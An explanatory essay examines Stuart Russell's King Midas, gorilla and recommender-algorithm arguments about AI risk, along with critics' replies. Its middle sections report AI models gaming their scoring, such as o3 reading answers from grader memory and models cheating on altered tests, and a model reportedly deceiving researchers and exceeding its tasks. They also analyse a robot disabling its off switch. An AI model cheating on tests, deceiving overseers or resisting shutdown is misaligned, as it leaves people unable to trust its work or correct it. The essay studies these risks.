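# Stuart Russell's King Midas, gorilla and recommender illustrations of AI risk

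## What did Russell argue in the interview?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has argued for more than a decade that humans could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI). He founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote the standard university AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In October 2019 Viking published his book for general readers, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In it he argues that researchers have built AI on a mistaken idea of what an intelligent machine is, and that this mistake becomes more dangerous as the machines become more capable.

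Three illustrations have helped that thesis reach a wide audience: the myth of King Midas, the situation of gorillas on a planet that humans dominate, and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. All three appear in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a June 2020 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast in which Robert Wiblin interviewed Russell about the book. Wiblin was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find careers that address major world problems.

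The day before the recording, Russell had sent the fourth edition of the textbook to its publisher. He told Wiblin that the opening chapters now said the field's usual account of AI was wrong, but the rest of the book still relied on that account because all the technical material was based on it. The search algorithms assume that the designer knows the goal and the costs exactly. Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical description of step-by-step choices with uncertain results, assume that the designer knows the reward exactly. In 2020 Russell had the outline of an alternative but few of the tools an engineer would need to apply it, and he expected to spend the next few years developing the missing material.

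### The standard model

Russell calls the usual account of machine intelligence the standard model. In this model, people give a machine an objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve that objective. The objective can be anything that designers build or train the machine to achieve, and it is assumed to be fixed and fully known.

The objective goes by different names in different fields, as Russell sets out in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected total as large as possible. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the total is

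$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Control engineers minimise a cost, typically the distance between what a system does and what they want it to do. Statisticians minimise an expected loss, which measures how far wrong their estimates are. Economists maximise utility, welfare or profit. In each field somebody writes the quantity down first, and the mathematics starts from there.

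Russell does not object to this as an account of human intelligence. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, so it makes sense to judge their reasoning by how well it serves them. He argues in the same essay that machines have no such entitlement, and that a sensible definition would have them pursue our objectives. The difference hardly matters in simulated chess, because the rules define winning. But he sees very little chance that anyone can state the objective completely and correctly for a machine outside the laboratory.

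In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell told Wiblin that many trained agents contain no instructions to read. He gave two common examples, Q-learning agents and policy search agents. A Q-learning agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action in each situation. A policy search agent doesn't use these estimates, and training directly adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the reward. In both cases the reward signal comes from the training set-up, and the finished agent holds no representation of what the reward was for, so it has nothing to inspect and find mistaken. "It's just an optimizer of that objective," Russell said. Wiblin compared it to his coffee grinder, which does not wonder whether it really wants to make coffee.

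Some systems, such as traditional chess programs, do look ahead and compare possible futures against an explicit goal. But their designers supply that goal as a given, so these systems are no better able to treat it as uncertain. Whether or not the goal is explicit, designers have to build in any uncertainty about the objective, which is why Russell spoke of a machine's "constitution" and said people must get it right from the beginning. He left open whether this requires an explicit model of human preferences, or whether engineers could build in the right behaviour without one, much as a program can play chess without being able to reason about the rules.

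### Midas, the gorillas and the recommender

In the episode's version of the myth, King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, but he had not realised that "everything" included his food and his daughter. The episode presents this as a classic case of a badly specified objective, like the stories about genies in which people end up wanting to undo their wishes. The King Midas problem occurs when a machine achieves exactly the objective it was given and the result is not what people wanted.

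Russell used gorillas to warn about making anything more intelligent than oneself. Their habitat, happiness and existence depend on human "moods and whims". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep control of their own future once machines are much more intelligent than they are. The interview included the caveat that humans, unlike gorillas, get to design the more intelligent party. It also included a call for good arguments that the design will hold before anyone goes ahead, especially if machine capabilities rise so fast that there is little time to notice and fix mistakes.

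The third illustration is YouTube's recommender algorithm, which the company typically sets to maximise something like viewing time. According to the episode, the algorithm has increased viewing time partly by pushing users towards more extreme political views, which make their next choice easier to predict.

All of this comes from Wiblin's own 19-minute introduction to the episode, which he included because he had only two hours with Russell and did not want to spend them on the book's basic thesis. He says he "largely cribbed" the summary from one that Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's centre, wrote for his AI Alignment Newsletter. Russell never mentions Midas or gorillas in the nearly two-hour conversation that follows. The producers at 80,000 Hours, not Russell, wrote the Midas line in the show notes, "we get too much of what we've asked for".

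The two labels are still Russell's own. A clip from another interview with him, AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, has a chapter headed "King Midas Problem", and the description of The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) lists the "gorilla problem" among the things he explains. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article he adapted from a chapter of the book, makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees, which survive "only because we deign to allow it". But the transcript suggests that he relied on the two stories less than one might think, since he had two hours to defend his view and used other material.

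Russell came closest to the Midas story when he briefly mentioned the "paperclip optimizer", a stock thought experiment about a machine that pursues paper clips at the expense of everything else, and when he told a story about Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures. As Russell remembered it, Sims wanted creatures that could run, and scored them by the top speed of their centre of mass. The winners were enormously tall trees that fell over, because they fell faster than any creature could run. Russell concluded that people are "really bad at designing objectives".

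The gorillas illustrate what happens when the less capable party has no say. Russell wants the less capable party to stay in charge of the more capable one, but he said that nature has no example of this relationship, and he knew of none in human societies either.

Russell relied mostly on the example of social media in the interview. When Wiblin asked how he was most likely to be wrong, Russell cited recommender algorithms as evidence that he was right. Wiblin pointed this out and asked again. Russell also described an online exchange with Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. By Russell's account, LeCun first said there was nothing to worry about, because no one would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell brought up click-through, the rate at which users click on what they see. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it and, when Russell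 asked why, said it had been the wrong objective. Later, Wiblin raised Shah's more hopeful view that developers will notice failures early and correct them. Russell replied that people had noticed the damage from social media and had not fixed it.

Russell's confidence in the recommender example wavered. He introduced it as "totally hypothetical", since he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google ran. A few minutes later he said that the algorithms had learned how to turn each user into a profitable stream of clicks, "End of story." In the 2019 article he wrote of "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", but in the later essay he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. The main example in the interview was therefore an empirical claim that Russell had inferred from how such algorithms ought to behave and had not checked against the systems themselves.

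### Misreadings he rejected

Wiblin asked what people most often get wrong about the book. Russell said the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker had cited him as someone not at all worried about AI. Russell's actual view was that things are heading in the wrong direction unless researchers "rip out everything we know about AI and start again". Others make the opposite mistake and think he is saying that a laptop will become superintelligent at any moment and start destroying the world. He also complained that journalists bring in killer robots. If he mentions autonomous weapons and existential risk within an hour of each other, they conclude that the weapons are the existential risk.

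The misreading that annoyed Russell most was that he feared machines would spontaneously become conscious. Professional philosophers reported this even after reading the book and talking to him for an hour or two. He regards consciousness as irrelevant to safety, though it would matter a great deal to whether machines have rights. The danger he has in mind requires only that a machine be good at achieving its objective.

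Russell was also careful not to base his case on an intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway progress, because readers could then conclude that everything is fine without one. He thought the argument for an explosion appeared correct in the abstract, though diminishing returns might stop the process. He assumed that people would have controls in place long before AI systems could build their own chip factories, and admitted that this made him sound "a little bit like Steven Pinker".

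### How far off is human-level AI?

In 2020, Russell generally declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because people take the answer out of context. When pressed at the end of the interview, he said it was "a fair way off". He found it odd that he was the one accused of alarmism when most AI researchers expected it sooner than he did. He thought the obstacle was a lack of ideas more than a lack of computing power, and he counted about half a dozen research problems still to solve. He expected broad partial advances along the way, including language systems within ten years that could extract information from everything humans have ever written.

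Russell's case for starting work early does not depend on a specific date. In the 2019 article, he wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution, since nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

Russell sounded more worried by the end of 2025. Four years earlier, when Whitworth asked how much he feared an existential threat, he had said it was not a "visceral fear". In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he said, "It feels quite a lot closer." But he doubted that chatbots would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least equal to humans in every respect, and thought they might have reached "pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the good text.

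In a German interview with Handelsblatt (2026) in January 2026, Russell said that AGI still needed new ideas. His gut feeling was that there was about a 25 per cent chance of the breakthroughs coming before the investment bubble burst. This estimate has no year attached, and the 2030 in the title of the Diary Of A CEO episode is the show's wording. Russell told Whitworth that he expects AGI eventually even if the bubble bursts.

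The talk of a plateau now looks wrong. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that AI was speeding up research and that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Russell's policy position has changed more than his forecasts have. In 2020 he told Wiblin that he would not advocate "any kind of ban on AI". In October 2025 he signed a letter that Whitworth describes as calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it can be made safe. Russell told Handelsblatt that the letter was not meant to demand a ban, only to set the condition that there be no AGI until scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it.

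In November 2026, Russell warned about nearer-term risks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reported him asking who stays in control as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, gain autonomy. Earlier that month, he had told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. He was forecasting misuse, not when machines will match humans. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he also repeated the central proposal of *Human Compatible*, that designers should build AI systems that remain uncertain about their goals.

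## Do the Midas and gorilla stories show that capable AI is dangerous?

The Midas and gorilla stories make the arguments for AI risk memorable, but that doesn't make the arguments sound. The Midas argument explains well how a machine with a badly chosen objective does harm, but it gives much less reason to think that nobody would catch the harm in time. The gorilla argument is weaker on its own, because it works only if something like the Midas argument is true.

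### The Midas argument

With its premises written out, the argument runs:

1. People cannot write down everything they care about, so any fixed objective they give a machine leaves something out.
2. The machine takes whatever actions score best on that objective.
3. Some of the best-scoring actions use up or damage what the objective leaves out.
4. The more options a machine can find and carry out, the more of these damaging actions it can take.
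5. So a very capable machine with a fixed objective will badly damage things people care about.

According to Quanta Magazine (2020), Russell defends the first premise by arguing that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight them correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

The warning is much older than Russell's book. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), wrote in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in once they have started. He wrote that with such a machine, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. Retellings of Midas tend to leave out Wiener's condition that people cannot stop the machine.

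A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a travel assistant scores trips only by how many minutes they take, and finds three.

| Trip | Minutes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled flight | 180 | $300 |
| Private charter | 179 | $4,300 |
| Flight that takes no luggage | 180 | $250 |

The assistant books the charter, paying 4,000 dollars to save one minute, because the score leaves out money. The developer notices and adds the price, counting one dollar as one minute. Now the scheduled flight scores 480 (lower is better), the charter 4,479 and the no-luggage flight 430. The assistant books the no-luggage flight because the score still leaves out luggage, and the traveller arrives without the samples she meant to show her client. An assistant that could search only the airlines' ordinary timetables would never have found the charter, so the same bad objective would have done no harm.

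Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and the machine's objective counts only some of them. For a simple case, let the person's welfare be

$$U = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 10$$

where the objective counts only $x$. The person would choose 5 of each, which gives $U \approx 3.2$. A weak optimiser that gets $x$ up to 9 leaves her with 2.2. A strong one that reaches 9.99 leaves her with −2.3, and there is no floor below that. The result depends on competition between what the objective counts and what it omits. Where the two do not compete, the omission may be harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the person can do better if she can update the objective as she goes.

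Karl Sims repaired the objective for the virtual creatures Russell described to Wiblin, which scored well for speed by growing tall and falling over. Sims explained in his 1994 paper, *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, that he let each creature settle on the ground before he started measuring, so that falling earned nothing. A designer can easily repair a bad objective when the creatures are simulated and he can run the experiment again.

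### Would anyone be that careless?

In a public Facebook thread in 2019, Yann LeCun argued that the danger would arise only in a fantasy world where people were "smart enough to design super-intelligent machines, yet ridiculously stupid" about the objectives. He said sensible engineers would put safeguard terms in the objective, keep a way to add more, and build other machines to police the first.

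Russell answered with the example of click-through, an objective that, by his account, LeCun admitted Facebook had used and then abandoned as wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would do such a thing, since a rich company with able engineers did. But Facebook did drop the objective, which is roughly what LeCun said engineers would do. LeCun's safeguards are also a weaker answer than they look, because somebody has to write the safeguard terms, and the travel assistant's developer had already added one.

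Steven Pinker made two arguments in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. One is that engineers have a safety culture in which they develop a technology step by step, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. He supported this by quoting Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", only about building bridges. Russell meant that AI researchers ought to think that way. Pinker took the remark as a description of how engineers already work, which partly explains why he cited Russell as unworried.

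Russell replied by recommending the television series *Chernobyl*. One disaster refutes the idea that a safety-minded age cannot have disasters, though Pinker could fairly answer that the Soviet nuclear industry was a poor example of safety culture. Russell's better point was that Pinker assumes a great deal of work will happen automatically, when nobody has done it yet. Researchers would have to rebuild their methods, and governments would have to write and enforce rules.

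Pinker has since written two long pieces on the subject in the magazine Quillette. He wrote the first, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), after Alexander, a blogger, had challenged him to a public debate for money. According to its standfirst, the dangers of AI are real, but "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander (2026) then called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In his second piece, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Both men now accept that AI poses a danger, but they disagree about how large it is.

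### Understanding a request and acting on it

Pinker also objects to the central premise of the Midas story. He argues that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so engineers could not forget to include these abilities in an intelligent machine. In his view, a machine that turned the king's dinner to gold would not be intelligent enough to conquer anything.

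This was a conjecture in 2018, and language models have since confirmed half of it. A current model asked for the quickest way to the airport usually won't suggest spending $4,000 to save a minute, even though the request doesn't mention money. The problem of machines taking words too literally is therefore shrinking, but it is only part of the Midas problem.

But knowing what somebody wants is different from trying to bring it about. A con artist, for example, understands his victim's wishes very well. A trained system's behaviour depends on what its training rewarded, and the people who set up the training had to choose a measurable stand-in for what they wanted.

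Researchers have caught models exploiting such stand-ins. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which looked for cheating on automatically scored tasks. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, about 30 per cent, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought a likely reason for the difference was that the research tasks let the model see how the scoring worked. On one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program but instead searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer and submitted that. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

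*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating with little need for judgement. It uses programming problems whose tests have been altered to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one version, built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Stricter instructions to stop and report a faulty test greatly reduced cheating on easier problems. So part of the problem lay in the instructions, and that part was easy to fix.

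These experiments fit the Midas argument closely. The developers wanted working software, but the objective was to pass the tests, and the models sacrificed working software to pass them even though they could describe the difference. The stakes were tiny, though, and 8 runs in 1,087 are far from showing a machine that sacrifices everything to its score. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic who posts as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

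Retellings of the Midas myth have meanwhile moved towards the version in which AI takes instructions too literally. The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses the myth in his book *God AI*. The introduction to an extract from it, *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh, 2026), describes the danger as a poorly thought-out prompt given to an advanced AI. Pinker's objection is strongest against that version, because models have become good at interpreting careless prompts sensibly. It is much weaker against a flaw in what the training rewarded.

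### Will people find the fault in time?

Rohin Shah, whose summary of *Human Compatible* Wiblin borrowed, accepts much of Russell's diagnosis but is more optimistic about the outcome. In a 2019 conversation with the research group AI Impacts, he put the chance of avoiding catastrophe from AI systems working against humans at roughly 90 per cent, even without extra effort from people who specialise in long-term risks. He expected capabilities to grow gradually, so that weaker systems would fail visibly first and developers would have strong reasons to fix the failures they saw. The Midas myth fits this view, because in Ovid's version Midas repents and the god Bacchus lets him wash the gift away in a river.

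Russell replies that people noticed the harm from social media and didn't fix it. That is a fair objection to the claim that people will fix a fault once they notice it, at least where the fault is profitable. But his reply assumes that the harm is real and that the algorithms cause it.

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions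 beyond its assigned tasks.

Russell was unsurprised, saying "I think it's about time" in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian summary of his remarks, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he retold the Midas story to explain the episode. He contrasted a laboratory robot, which is mostly predictable and can only roll to the lift or display a greeting, with a system that has far more ways to act in the open world. He said he began using the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to aim for machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

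GPT-6.1 Astra is less clearly a Midas case, because Midas got exactly what he asked for, while the model reportedly did things its users had told it not to do. The story fits if OpenAI's training unintentionally rewarded deception, in the way that scoring a model by tests rewards cheating on them. But training can also leave a model pursuing something that nobody rewarded. The published accounts of Astra's tests do not establish which happened, and better-written objectives would help only with the first kind of failure.

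The episode gives Shah's view some support, because the developer looked for faults, found them and gave up a product launch. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, according to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the model's released predecessor (OpenAI, 2026). But the decision to give up the launch was voluntary, and testing is less reliable when a model tries to deceive its testers. According to InternetUA's summary, Russell dismissed a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow the pace of development. He wanted governments to certify models before release, as they certify passenger aircraft.

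### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

People can make these corrections only if the machine lets them. Russell uses his quip about coffee to argue that it might not, and this argument connects the Midas and gorilla stories.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a probability $p$ that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect $1 - p$. If it first disables the switch, at a cost $c$, it can expect $1 - c$. Disabling the switch is the better plan whenever

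$$c < p$$

Russell described a toy case like this in the Facebook thread with LeCun, and stressed that the robot needs neither hatred nor a survival instinct. Almost any objective, not just fetching coffee, gives a machine some reason to stay switched on, because it can rarely achieve anything once it is off.

The argument holds only if the robot knows about the switch, can reach it and plans far enough ahead for it to matter. A chess program meets none of these conditions. LeCun pointed out that the robot's reason for resisting disappears when the coffee arrives, and that a designer could add a penalty for resisting. He is right about the toy case, where a penalty bigger than the reward for the coffee would stop the robot from resisting. In a kitchen, the robot might lock the door so that nobody can get to the switch. A penalty for touching the switch would not cover that, so the designer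 would again have to list everything that matters.

Some writers think such scenarios project human drives onto machines. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. That may well be true of the tales, but the inequality above does not depend on a will to survive, so a critic has to show that real systems do not meet its conditions.

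The science writer Philip Ball objects to who is making the case that AI is dangerous. The standfirst to *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) contends that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. In another article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. He complains that the press hardly questioned Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10 per cent. Ball is right that a job at an AI company does not make such a number reliable, and the Midas and coffee arguments do not provide one. But his objection has little force against the arguments themselves, since Wiener published the main one in 1960, when there was no AI industry to impose it.

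### The gorilla argument

The coffee argument gives a machine a motive for resisting people. Whether it would succeed depends on what it can do, and here Russell turns to the gorillas:

1. Humans control what happens to gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. People may build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
3. Greater intelligence would give those machines the same kind of control over people.
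4. So human lives could come to depend on what the machines are trying to achieve.

Some AI experts have denied the second premise, though few people would now agree with them. Russell compared them to cancer biologists announcing that there will never be a cure, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

Unlike gorillas, who did not design humans, people will design the machines. This difference would fully answer the gorilla argument if people could reliably give a machine the objective they intended, but the Midas argument is a reason to doubt that they can. Without that doubt, the gorilla argument shows only that designing machines carelessly would be dangerous.

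The third premise is the weakest. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, traces the gorilla comparison to a 2015 radio interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and objects that it depicts helplessness without giving a mechanism. He argues that anyone who uses it should name what the machine can accomplish and explain how that becomes power over people who may oppose it. Calling the machine "much smarter" does neither. This is a fair criticism of the story, but the longer arguments for AI risk fill in some of the steps. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give separate arguments that machine ability will not stop at the human level, that such machines will pursue goals, and that the goals will probably be wrong. They define superintelligence to include economic and military ability, which is closer to power than a test score is.

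A highly capable program controls nothing if it has no access to money, machinery or people. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) reviewed the unstated assumptions in arguments for existential risk from AI and urged researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on how people build AI into society. On this view, the gorilla problem depends largely on what people choose to connect each AI system to.

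The first premise is also open to doubt. Walsh wrote in the Big Issue, "Our super-power isn't actually our intelligence but our society." A single human in a forest is no match for a gorilla, and people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they had farms or rifles. Russell came close to conceding this in the interview when he said that children who grow up without human company do not learn to speak, and that scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture.

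Even if human power comes from culture, machines will not necessarily lack it. Language models learn from what people have written, and developers can run thousands of copies that exchange messages. Walsh himself regards companies as superintelligent entities that people have already made, according to a review of *God AI* in The Point (2026), because Apple can build an iPhone and no human can do so alone. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe AI agents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 working together to cheat on tasks, acquiring resources and internet access, and appointing leaders. They have campaigned for years on the danger and tell the story as dramatically as they can, but the behavior they describe is a crude form of cooperation.

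However, the cultural explanation makes a quick takeover harder to picture. Humans built their institutions over thousands of years and still run them. Machines would have to work through those institutions or replace them, and the people in them, unlike gorillas, can read warnings about AI and refuse to give machines access.

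## Do recommendation algorithms change people to make them more predictable?

Recommendation algorithms probably don't change people to make them more predictable in the way Russell described, though nobody has run the experiment that would settle it. Experiments on real feeds show that the choice of posts can slightly change some political attitudes. None of them shows that these changes helped an algorithm meet its objective, and unless they do, social media is not an example of a machine manipulating people for that purpose.

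Russell's claim has five parts:

1. A recommender algorithm maximises engagement, such as clicks or viewing time.
2. What it shows people can change what they want or believe.
3. Some of these changes make people easier to predict, which raises engagement later.
4. People with extreme political views are the easiest to predict, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes.
5. This has already happened to enough people to affect politics.

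Russell is much less cautious in *Human Compatible* than in the interview, where he called the account "totally hypothetical". In the book, he states the mechanism as fact, blames it for a revival of fascism and suggests that it could yet break up NATO and the EU.

### Why Russell blames reinforcement learning

A recommender built with supervised learning uses past behaviour to predict whether a user will click on an item, and shows her the one she is most likely to click. With reinforcement learning, the reward can cover a long series of items, so training can favour an item that gets few clicks now if it leads to more clicks later.

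Suppose a user clicks on half of the items that match her current taste. Ten such items bring 5 clicks. Now suppose that three other items, which she clicks on only 30 per cent of the time, change her taste so that she clicks on 80 per cent of what follows. The ten items then bring

$$3 \times 0.3 + 7 \times 0.8 = 6.5$$

clicks. A supervised system would never pick the three nudging items, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. A system trained on the ten-item total would pick them, without any representation of the user's opinions. But the result depends on how far ahead the reward counts.

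| Items counted | Clicks from current taste | Clicks from nudging first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

Whether the system gains from nudging her also depends on how much the nudging raises her later click rate. If the rate rose only to 0.55, the ten items would bring 4.75 clicks, and the system would get more clicks by not changing her taste.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff made an objection of this kind in 2021. He accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change people's preferences, but he doubted that existing ones did. He argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be small compared with the noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. His point about noise is the easier one to answer, because a platform with billions of users can average much of it out.

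Freitas-Groff also pointed out that introducing someone to a channel she had never heard of is different from changing what she wants. Both can lead to more clicks later, so a platform's click records alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### Which platforms use it?

Russell was right that some large platforms have used reinforcement learning. Facebook engineers described in 2018 how they used it to decide which notifications to send. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement learning recommender they had tested on live YouTube traffic. The New York Times reported the same year that the recommender had raised views across the site by nearly 1 per cent.

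However, Chen and colleagues added up the reward over only four to ten hours. That is long enough to reward the system for drawing someone into an evening of videos, but far too short to reward it directly for a change in political outlook that increases the reward over months.

X, formerly Twitter, published ranking code in 2023 that works more like supervised learning. It predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each post, and combines the predictions into a score. Companies disclose little about their current systems, so this list is incomplete.

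The book's example of an objective is click-through, but YouTube switched to watch time and session length around 2011 or 2012, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). Russell's argument works equally well with either measure.

A recommender trained with supervised learning can still shift people's preferences. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe a loop in which people click on some kinds of content more than others, the recommender shows them more of what they click on, their views move towards what they see, and they click even more selectively. None of this requires the recommender to plan. Russell conceded to Wiblin that supervised learning could narrow people's interests, but he did not think it would deliberately push those interests in a particular direction. A company could also cause some of this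 push itself by testing several versions of an algorithm for months and keeping the one that held users longest.

### The simulations

Much of the early evidence came from simulated users. In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated news readers. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations so that its later ones, which catered to their polarised tastes, would succeed more often. Russell's book describes almost exactly this mechanism.

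In 2022 Russell co-wrote the paper *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They proposed estimating before deployment how a recommender would change its users, and penalising it for changes outside a range judged safe. In their simulations, the penalised recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

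These studies showed that training can find the strategy when it exists, but not that it exists for real people, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond. Different assumptions give different results. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who can change how much they consume in response to what they see, and the platform earns least from those who cut back.

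### Does YouTube lead people to extremes?

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead to more partisan viewing than people would choose for themselves. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always taking the top recommendation.

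On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, and the gap was widest for the most partisan users. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped reflecting their earlier viewing after about 30 videos, but the homepage took longer.

This is good evidence against the popular "rabbit hole" story, in which YouTube serves ever more extreme videos. But automated accounts have no opinions to change, so the experiment measures only what the algorithm shows. The data also come from after 2019, when YouTube substantially changed its recommendations, and Russell was writing about the earlier system.

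### Do recommendations change opinions?

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how recommendations affect opinions, with 8,883 people and more than 130,000 manipulated recommendations. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a starting video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Some participants got three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side.

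The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it for conservatives by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed, though. The only two shifts in policy attitudes that remained significant after statistical correction were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slanted recommendations did not reliably make people stay longer either, as one group of moderates stayed 7.3 minutes longer and another left 4.9 minutes sooner.

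People spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues argue that this is long by the standards of persuasion experiments, many of which find effects after a minute or two. They also accept that they cannot rule out effects that build up over months or occur in a few susceptible people.

Experiments on live feeds have run for longer. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one for some users. In 2023, the researchers reported that these users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but showed no detectable change in polarisation or political attitudes.

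In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. As in the Meta experiment, turning the algorithm off did not change political attitudes. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved an index of their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

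The algorithm had also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. An experiment that turns off the algorithm for people who have used it for years may therefore miss effects it has already had on them. However, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

This is the best evidence that an algorithmic feed can change what people think, and that the change can last. It fits the rest of Russell's account less well. He predicted that users would move towards whichever extreme made them easier to predict, but on X opinions moved in one direction, mostly among Republicans and independents. The feed had no significant effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation (how much people prefer their own party to the other). X's published code shows that it ranked posts using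 predictions of engagement, so a feed can apparently shift opinions without the long-run planning that Russell blames.

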